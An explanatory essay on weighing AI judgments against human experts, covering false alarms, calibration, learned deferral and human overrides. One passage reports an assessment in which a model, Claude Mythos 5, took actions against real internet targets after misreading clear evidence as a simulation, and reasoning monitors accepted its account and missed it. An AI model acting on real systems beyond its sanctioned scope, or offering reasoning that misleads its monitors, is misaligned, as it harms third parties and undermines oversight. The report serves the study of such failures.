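Suppose 1,000 people wear the monitor and 5% of them have a critical disorder during the recording. The AI flags about 49 of the 50 who have one. It also flags about 147 of the 950 who don't, so about three in four of its flags are false alarms. If monitoring continued for 28 days and found no new cases, that share would rise to about 85%. Longer monitoring usually finds new cases, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether true cases or false alarms increase faster.

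This is much worse than the study's result, in which 82% of fibrillation reports were correct. One reason is that the rate of 12 per 1,000 covers five critical disorders, not just fibrillation. Another is the assumed base rate, since about 12% of the study's patients had fibrillation alone. The AI's reliability also differed greatly between disorders. When it reported a fast rhythm of the lower chambers lasting at least ten seconds, it was right only 27% of the time, compared with 68% for the technicians.

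The illustration also assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across patients, but in practice they cluster. Someone with frequent extra beats may set off dozens while most people set off none. The rate of 12 is a median, and the middle half of the underlying values ranges from 6 to 74. Multiplying a median by a number of days gives only a rough idea of the average.

Johnson and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 6.3% over full recordings. If this is the share of patients with at least one false alarm, those patients had between two and three each, and the false share in the illustration falls from 75% to about 55%. With implanted monitors, the number of suspected episodes can vary widely between patients. In *Loop Recorder Detected High Rate of Atrial Fibrillation Recurrence*, the devices stored a median of 15 per patient between visits, with a range of 1 to 1,040. Cardiologists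 confirmed 337 of 566 episodes as fibrillation.

Clustering makes a summary figure such as "94% of alarms were correct" hard to interpret. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* followed 172 stroke patients with implanted monitors for a median of 1,323 days. The devices sent 17,742 alarms for suspected fibrillation, and doctors classified only 1,121 (6%) as false alarms in patients without a diagnosis. But 16,573 of the alarms came from patients whose fibrillation doctors had already confirmed. Of the 1,169 alarms from patients not yet diagnosed, 48 were correct and led to a diagnosis, and 1,121 (96%) were false. An overseer deciding whether a new patient has fibrillation should use the 96% figure.

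*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring services under growing strain from reviewing transmitted episodes, many of them false or irrelevant, and studies an AI filter that suppresses false alerts. Such a filter can save a great deal of time, but one program then determines which of another program's findings a doctor will see.

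### Conditions that change

The calculations so far assume that the AI's error rates stay the same. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues found that these rates can change a great deal between a test on old data and live use (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

Google's mammography AI scores each case, and a threshold determines which scores lead to a recall for further tests. In a retrospective study of 115,973 women, the AI detected more cancers than the first human reader and recalled slightly more women, 6.5% against 5.5%. The researchers then ran it live at two London screening services, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using data from 2016, and the live test began in late 2023.

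| | AI recall rate | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The second service still didn't meet that target.

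By the usual measure of how well scores rank cases, the AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well in live use as it had on the old data. But a score that had justified a recall in 2016 no longer did. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer X-ray machines, a different mix of patients, and human readers who had become more reluctant to recall. In the retrospective data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same maker. Another million mammograms from the older machine would have made the threshold more precise for that machine without improving it for the newer one.

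The researchers noticed the problem because human readers were assessing the same women. It takes years to find out which of the women who weren't recalled had cancer, so the researchers couldn't yet know who was right and used the recall rate as a stand-in. In the retrospective study, the AI had identified a quarter of the cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds, and a threshold that brings it closer to human readers may lose some of that advantage. A sudden rise in disagreement is a good reason to check whether conditions have changed, but it doesn't show whether the change has misled the AI or the human readers.

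Such a change can also be hard to spot. Cancer is rare in screening, and recall rates at the two services varied considerably from week to week, so a real change can look like ordinary variation for some time. The heart monitor has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the patient starts a new drug or an electrode moves on day five, the first four days are a poor guide to how the AI performs over the other ten.

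### Evidence read through a wrong premise

An AI can also record everything accurately and still misread it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of several incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

In the case Anthropic examined most closely, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It encountered many signs that its surroundings were real but mostly described them as features of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed the output that followed each action, without the preceding history, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model in the original run had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real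 after only about 1% of its actions.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies were asked a direct question and the original model was not. The original model didn't address the question after 27% of its actions, but after another 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, so it clearly interpreted much of the evidence differently from the copies. Anthropic concludes that the accumulated context had biased its interpretation.

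The model didn't correct its mistake as evidence accumulated. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. Hundreds of actions later, with far more evidence available, it did so in almost none. The share recovered to around 40% only late in the run, after the software condensed the model's history for the second time.

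A little arithmetic shows how a long record can fail in this way. Suppose the odds that a setting is real start at 1 to 1,000, and each new sign is twice as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The first sign raises the odds to only 1 in 500, so it is reasonable to go on assuming a simulation. Ten independent signs multiply the odds by 1,024 and make the two possibilities about equally likely. A judge who weighs each sign separately against the original 1 to 1,000 will dismiss all ten, and would dismiss a thousand more. (If the ten signs all have the same cause, they count as roughly one, and dismissing them may be right.)

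Monitoring depends on assumptions, and a brief inspection is sometimes the best way to test them. If a clinic has filed someone else's recording under a patient's name, two weeks of flawless readings are irrelevant to that patient, and a cardiologist can find the mistake by comparing serial numbers.

### When the overseer sees only a summary

The family doctor is unlikely to look at 14 days of heartbeats. The doctor usually gets a page or two from the AI, with a diagnosis and a few sample strips. Johnson and colleagues point out that if AI replaced the technicians, large amounts of the data would go unseen by any health professional. Physicians would confirm only the episodes that the AI had selected. A cardiologist could look at a strip and reject a false alarm, but couldn't catch an episode the AI had missed, because that strip would never reach the cardiologist.

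An AI's explanation of its findings can mislead the people and programs that check it. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models' written reasoning stated. It now regrets making such strong claims based on that reasoning. Anthropic also tested new monitoring programs that review a model's reasoning afterwards. These programs would not have flagged the Mythos 5 run because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

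An overseer who can't read the whole record can ask for more than the AI's conclusion. With the heart monitor, it would help the doctor to see the dates of the episodes, the times when the signal was unreadable, and some random strips from the periods the AI classified as normal. Random strips are a poor way to find brief episodes that the AI missed. If missed episodes filled 2% of the fortnight, the doctor would need well over a hundred strips, just as with separate ECGs, to be fairly sure of seeing one. But if a bad electrode spoiled a third of the recording, ten random strips would reveal the problem 98% of the time.

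## Turning track records and confidence into weights

The overseer needs to know how accurate the AI is in the cases where it disagrees with the expert. This can differ from its overall accuracy, because its track record includes many easy cases on which the expert agreed. An AI that is right in 90% of all cases may not be right in 90% of its disputes with an expert.

### Accuracy when the two disagree

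On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two conflicting judges is right. Call the AI's accuracy *a* and the expert's *h*. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and only the expert in a share *h*(1 − *a*). So:

**chance that the AI is right in a dispute = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]**

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%. In 100 cases, only the AI will be right in about 18, and only the expert in about 8. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 69% of the time and the expert 31%, even though the expert is right in 80% of all cases.

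The expert's accuracy and the AI's accuracy must both be measured on the question in dispute. A cardiologist may read a ten-second ECG almost perfectly and still be a poor judge of what the heart did over the whole fortnight.

The 69% is an average over two kinds of dispute, and the AI's chance of being right can differ greatly between them. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, and each judge is as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. When the AI reports the condition and the expert denies it, the AI is right only 20% of the time. When the AI denies it and the expert reports it, the AI is right 95% of the time. In both cases the two judgments together multiply the odds that the AI is right by 2.25, but the base rate for its claim is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. An overseer who accepted the diagnosis only when both judges made it would be right in about 95%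 of cases, more often than either judge alone, but would miss 28% of the patients who have the condition.

### Errors on the same cases

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. A blurred image, for example, can mislead both the expert and the AI. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases. In the table, the accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but both judges are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 2.

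| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the expert right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Both wrong when they agree | 3% | 9% |

The correlation makes the AI more credible in a dispute because the expert now catches only 2 of the AI's 10 errors, while the AI still catches 12 of the expert's 20. But agreement becomes less reassuring, because an overseer who investigated only the disputes would miss all eight shared errors.

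A formula in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) links these counts to the correlation ρ between the two judges' errors. If the error rates are *e* and *f*:

**share both wrong = e × f + ρ × √[e(1 − e) × f(1 − f)]**

Here this equals 2% plus 12% times ρ, so the right-hand column of the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of two-thirds, the expert would catch none of the AI's errors, and the AI would be right in every dispute.

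Measured correlations between human and AI errors vary widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found an error correlation of 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure is hard to interpret because the human forecasts for ForecastBench had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice what someone would get by always answering 50%. This suggests that the data contain something other than ordinary forecasting error.

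Direct counts of disputes are better than any formula, and *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* provides some. Medical experts diagnosed 200 hospital cases and were right in 162, or 81%. They were right in 148 of the 158 cases where a language model agreed with them, but in only 14 of the 42 where it disagreed. The model's disagreement was a strong warning sign, even though the experts were more accurate overall. The model was not necessarily right in the 28 disputes where the experts were wrong, because a diagnosis has many possible answers and both could have been wrong. The model also seems to have received the expert's diagnosis as an input, so the two opinions were not independent.

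### Adding up confidence

When both judges give only yes-or-no answers and the base rate is 50%, the overseer can do no better than follow the more accurate judge in every dispute. If that judge is the AI, the expert's objection makes the AI's answer less certain but never reverses the decision. If both judges also report their confidence in each case, the objection can sometimes reverse it.

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, which is the same as adding their logarithms, the *log-odds*. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds. If two judges are calibrated and their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed:

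**combined log-odds = AI's log-odds + expert's log-odds − log-odds of the base rate**

The last term is there because each judge has already taken the base rate into account, and it should count only once.

Suppose the base rate is 50%, the AI is 90% sure that the patient fibrillated, and the cardiologist is 70% sure that the patient did not. Their log-odds for fibrillation are 2.20 and −0.85, which sum to 1.35, or a 79% probability of fibrillation. If the cardiologist were 95% sure, the sum would be −0.75, or a 32% probability, and the overseer should side with the cardiologist.

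With a lower base rate, an apparent objection can support the diagnosis. If 13% of such patients have fibrillation and the cardiologist puts the chance at 30%, the cardiologist must have found some evidence for it. Combining that 30% with the AI's 90% gives 96%. A family doctor who heard only "probably not" would have lowered the AI's estimate instead of raising it.

Poorly calibrated confidence makes the sum inaccurate. If the AI is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90%, its evidence cancels that of the cardiologist who is 70% sure of the opposite, and the 79% in the first example should have been 50%. Such errors matter most near certainty, where a judge who claims 99% when 90% is justified overstates the odds elevenfold.

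If the AI and the cardiologist both relied on the same noisy strip of recording, adding their log-odds counts that strip twice. For two equally skilled judges with bell-shaped errors and a 50% base rate, dividing the sum by 1 + ρ corrects for this, where ρ is the correlation between their evidence. If each judge is 80% sure of the same answer, their combined confidence should be 94% when their evidence is independent, but only 86% when the correlation is 0.5.

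### Checking the confidence

To check calibration, an overseer can build a reliability table by grouping past judgments by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The *Brier score* summarises the same record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A judge who always claims 90% but is right 70% of the time also scores 0.25, and would have scored 0.21 by stating 70%.

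Weather forecasters and physicians are the classic contrast in calibration among human experts. When American forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. Physicians who estimated the chance of pneumonia before seeing a chest X-ray gave numbers that were far too high, and most of the patients they thought likely to have it did not. Forecasters state a number every day and soon learn the outcome, feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Physicians may never learn what happened to a patient. They may also have overestimated partly out of caution, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. An estimate raised by caution is partly a decision, so the overseer should not combine it with other estimates as if it were purely a belief.

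AI models differ in calibration as much as human professions do. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. Some questions had answers the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ranged from a best of 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to a worst of 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating a confidence that matched the odds. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers correct. The most accurate model had almost the same Brier score with 82.7% correct, so the volunteer knew less but was better at recognising which answers were guesses.

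A good score on one kind of task is a poor predictor of performance on another. On proof exercises in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), even the three best-calibrated models had an average gap of 12 or 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Gemini 3, the second-best performer, had a gap of 27 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers to research questions. Where the evidence was easy to find, those answers averaged 98.5% stated confidence, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

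The gap between GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence of 98.5% and its observed accuracy of 82.9% would be enough to change a decision. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that the model is wrong and the base rate is 50%. Using the stated confidence gives the model a 94% chance of being right, while using the observed accuracy gives 55%.

Unfamiliar cases are the hardest test, because neither the judge nor the overseer has a track record on them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or were unclearly stated.

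| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for someone who knew the overall success rate and gave every problem a 10% chance. The test was harsh because the model chose problems for which its own estimates were high, which favors overestimates. The estimates were also for its own success within a limited campaign, not the probability that a diagnosis was correct.

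Yet the model's estimates ranked the problems usefully. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Among the 17 problems with an estimate of at least 75%, the model solved 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. An overseer can use confidence like this by reading "80%" as the share of past 80% claims that proved correct. But estimating that share takes data. The 37.5% in the table is three problems out of eight, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 69%.

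### Weighing two measurements

Suppose the dispute is about a quantity, such as the salt content of a field's soil. A network of sensors has taken 10,000 readings, and an agronomist takes 16 samples on one visit. Individual readings from either source have a standard deviation of 10. The agronomist's samples are unbiased, but the sensors have a bias of unknown direction, typically about 5, perhaps because they all sit near the irrigation channels.

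Averaging *n* independent readings divides their variance by *n* but leaves the bias alone. If the two sources' errors are independent, the combined estimate has the smallest expected squared error when each source's average gets a weight proportional to:

**1 / (variance of the average + typical bias squared)**

The agronomist's average has a variance of 100/16, or 6.25, and no bias. The sensors' average has a variance of 0.01 and a squared bias of 25. The weights are therefore 1/6.25 and 1/25.01, which gives the agronomist 80% of the weight. An overseer who ignored the bias would give the sensors 99.8%.

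With a bias of 5, the sensor record is worth at most four unbiased readings (100 divided by 25), however long it runs. Meng's formula showed that selective gaps in a record limit its value in the same way. If the sensors report 30 and the agronomist 24, the combined estimate is 25.2, with a typical error of about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.5 from the agronomist's samples alone.

If the direction of the bias is known, the overseer should subtract it before weighting. The weights also assume that the bias and variance figures are right, and a large conflict gives reason to doubt them. Here the two averages should typically differ by about 5.6. A difference of 20 would be very unlikely, so the overseer should look for a broken sensor or a mislabelled sample instead of averaging the two.

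The typical bias must be estimated from past comparisons with a trusted measurement, and there may be few of these. Suppose the figure of 5 comes from only five fields, whose biases are normally distributed around zero. The 95% confidence interval for the typical bias then runs from about 3 to 12, so the agronomist's share of the weight ranges from 61% to 96%.

### Models that learn the weights

A statistical model can estimate accuracy, calibration and correlation together from past cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested one on 4,800 distorted photographs in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). People chose one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Image-recognition programs gave a probability for every label.

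The model assumes that each judge gives every label a hidden score, that the correct label tends to score higher, and that the two judges' scores may be correlated. It uses photographs with known labels to estimate how well each judge's scores separate right from wrong labels, how strongly the two judges' scores are correlated, and how a person's hidden score becomes a rating of low, medium or high. It then uses these estimates to infer the most probable label for a new photograph from the two judges' answers.

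For the most distorted photographs, combining only the two chosen labels gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's and the program's confidence, along with a correction for the labels each tended to confuse, raised this to 74.8%. The program's confidence helped most. The human confidence ratings helped about as much as the correction, although collecting them took only one extra question per photograph.

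The correlation between hidden scores was about 0.4 for a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. A person paired with a program therefore often did better than two people or two programs, even if one of the pair was the weaker judge, but only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a higher correlation can help when one judge is much better than the other, as in the example where the AI's share of disputes won rose to 86%.

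The model needs photographs for which the correct label, the human's answer and the program's output are known. Each participant labelled only 200 photographs, so the researchers gave everyone the same parameters. As a result, the model does not distinguish skilled observers from careless ones. An overseer dealing with a particular cardiologist would want to know more about that person.

### Learning when to defer

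Other systems learn which judge to use for each case instead of combining the two judgments. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that kind of case as the AI's best answer is. To learn this rule, the system needs past cases that include the data the AI saw, the expert's answer, and the truth.

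Mozannar and Sontag train the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI can concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. In one test, a simulated expert classified five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a system that estimated the AI's and the expert's confidence separately.

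They also derived a limit on how far a learned rule can fall short of the best one. The limit depends on both the number of cases and the number of expert errors among them. This makes sense because a system cannot learn where an expert goes wrong from cases in which the expert was right. An expert with 95% accuracy makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the system has to find a pattern in those 50.

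A hospital usually can't retrain an AI it has bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which works with an existing AI and uses only its confidence score. CoDoC estimates from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, and smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them. It then sends new cases to a clinician if their scores fall in the range where it estimates that clinicians do better, and lets the AI decide the rest.

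The researchers tested CoDoC on historical mammograms from 25,856 British women. The usual procedure, with two readers and arbitration, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC, deferring to the same procedure, reached 68.3% and 96.9%, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The researchers had trained the deferral rule on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used a further 48,586 to choose its settings.

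With less data, the results are harder to judge. On one American data set, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. It kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points. Dvijotham and colleagues also report improvements at a new American site after tuning on just 40 local cases.

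CoDoC failed to help with the two strongest of five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, both of which were much better than the radiologists. To find out whether more data would have helped, the researchers let the deferral rule learn from the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule produced almost no improvement. If an AI is more accurate than the radiologists at every level of its own confidence, its confidence score can't identify cases that it should defer to them.

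CoDoC decides whether to rely on the AI or the clinician before the clinician has looked, so it never uses the clinician's answer or reasons. It would treat the cardiologist who found a loose electrode the same as one who had only seen ten seconds of normal rhythm. An overseer could adapt the method by using only past disputes to estimate accuracy at each score, but would have far fewer cases to learn from.

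The system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) uses a person's own estimate to decide whether to show them an algorithm's. People first estimated the risk that a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. The system was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognize when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. In a new experiment it made the right choice 74% of the time, compared with 58% when it showed the estimate at random. But the participants were online workers, and they still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone on a score based on squared error (0.781 against 0.801).

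Later systems address particular weaknesses:

- **Too many deferrals.** Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the AI's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69% with no loss on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.
- **New hospitals.** *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a decision model like CoDoC's to scarring of the liver. On internal and external data it cut the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising advanced scarring, and the AI at recognising early scarring.
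- **New experts.** The method in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) learns from a handful of past decisions by each expert, in the extreme case from 20 labelled examples, and fills in the expert's probable answers on other cases.
- **Changing experts.** *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating its rule as experts come and go or their skills change.

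The last two worked in tests with simulated experts, who are much easier to learn about than real ones. In the 2025 study, each expert was always right about some kinds of image and always wrong about the others, so a few examples revealed a lot. It would take far more examples to detect that a cardiologist's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% on a certain kind of recording.

Learned deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested an AI that flagged offensive tweets. Its false-alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was only 3 points. When a rule chose between the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

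### When past disputes are few

Even a large archive may contain few disputes. With accuracies of 90% and 80% and independent errors, 100 cases produce about 26 disputes. If the AI was right in 18 of these, its estimated accuracy in disputes is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 83%. After checking the truth in 100 cases, the hospital still could not rule out that the AI and the expert were equally likely to be right when they disagreed. Splitting the 26 disputes by type of patient, by expert or by the AI's confidence would leave very few in each group.

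A reasonable compromise is to start from the disagreement formula and let real disputes gradually replace it. The overseer might treat the formula's answer as if it came from 20 earlier disputes in which the AI was right 14 times. If the AI is then right in only 3 of the first 10 real disputes, the estimate becomes 17 out of 30, or 57%. The number 20 depends on how far the overseer trusts the formula, and it should be lower if the overall accuracies come from another hospital or an older version of the AI.

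Byun and Wilder asked how an overseer can safely use an AI's answers without knowing how good the AI is. An overseer who does know can benefit from any new information in the answers. One who knows only that the AI is at least somewhat informative can still be sure of improving on average by giving its answers a small weight, provided the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the human's. If they are, improvement is certain only when the AI is good enough, or the human unreliable enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder tried to remove the correlation by changing the models' instructions, for example by asking for a contrarian view. They made it negative in only one of 12 attempts, and in that case the combined forecast had a squared error 6.5% lower than the best forecast from the human judgments alone.

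The disputes that people remember are also a biased sample. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider cases in which a clinician decides differently with an AI than without it. If the AI leads the clinician to miss a cancer, a review will probably uncover the reason, but nobody has much reason to ask how a cancer was found. In their illustrative figures, the AI improves the decision in 59% of these cases. They also assume that reviewers notice 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and only 1% of those found because of it, with similarly lopsided figures for false alarms. On those assumptions, the AI improved the decision in only about 7% of the cases that anyone notices.

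Asking the experts won't fix this because, as Lehner and Yeo point out, they tend to overestimate their own accuracy and to believe in hindsight that they would have avoided the AI's mistakes. A hospital that wants usable counts should have its experts record their judgments before they see the AI's, then establish the truth in a random sample of cases, including some where the two agreed.

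## When a human who overrides the machine is right

A count of past disputes describes the typical dispute, but an expert sometimes knows something that makes the present one unusual. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that his patient has just broken a leg, nobody would stick with the formula, however good its record.

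### The broken leg

Bayes' rule explains why. The formula's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the fracture is a new finding with its own likelihood ratio. If fresh fractures are 100 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go to the cinema, the odds fall to 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. The formula omits broken legs because they are so rare that its makers had none in their data. For the same reason, its track record doesn't show how accurate it is for someone with a broken leg.

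Meehl thought that few of a clinician's reasons are as good as a broken leg. Anyone can verify a fracture, its effect on walking is well known, and the prediction doesn't depend on a theory about the professor's personality. Other psychologists wanted far more room for individual judgment. Gordon Allport called it a fatal non sequitur to argue that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. But every delinquent is an individual, so an overseer can't use individuality to identify which of the formula's predictions will fail.

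*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. This can happen even to an observer who catches every real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a broken leg. The observer correctly reverses all 20, but also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 10% of the other 980 cases. Reversing those 98 predictions fixes 8 errors by luck and makes 90 correct predictions wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 83.8%. To beat the formula, the observer would have to keep the rate of false sightings below about 2.4%.

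The wider evidence also favours formulas. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared human judgment with a fixed statistical rule on questions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a brief inspection. However, these studies mostly compared a person's predictions with a rule's. Someone who overrides a machine sees its answer first and rejects it only in selected cases, which could be the ones where people do best.

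### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to find out whether an override was right, because the outcome is often visible only for the option that someone chose. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm rated as safe, the defendant has no chance to miss a court date, and nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. If the family doctor accepts the cardiologist's objection and orders no more monitoring, any later episodes go unrecorded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that it is worst where experts always make the same choice, because there are then no outcomes for the other option and the usual statistical corrections fail.

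Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended jail for those who scored 6. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of the people it would have jailed.

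Some judges are more lenient than others. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate and asked whose releases would lead to less misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This required estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court's rota made that easier by assigning cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

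Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 14% of those commit misconduct. Extending this trend in a straight line suggests that 16% would commit misconduct if everyone in the group were released, as the algorithm recommends. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs until they had an estimate to compare with each judge.

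Without this step, Angelova and colleagues could show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a range they got by assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant. With it, they estimated the share at 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones.

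The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been accused of serious violence while on release.

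These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the study shows little about what an expert learns from meeting someone. The law also allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A doctor, by contrast, may override an AI because the patient fears the treatment, so a worse score on one outcome wouldn't prove a worse decision.

### Exceptions to a hiring test

Employers have the same gap in their evidence, since they rarely see how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over either. In an average applicant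 pool, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

The researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed, because half left within about three months and the first weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it. Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these hires made up for it by working faster.

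A manager might have had good reason to make exceptions if that month's green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. The greens in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference is too small to be sure of. They stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them.

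The firms kept no record of job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all found other work would appear to be making exceptions. The results held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The results don't rule out a few good exceptions, because they compare managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer.

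### Overrides that corrected a fault

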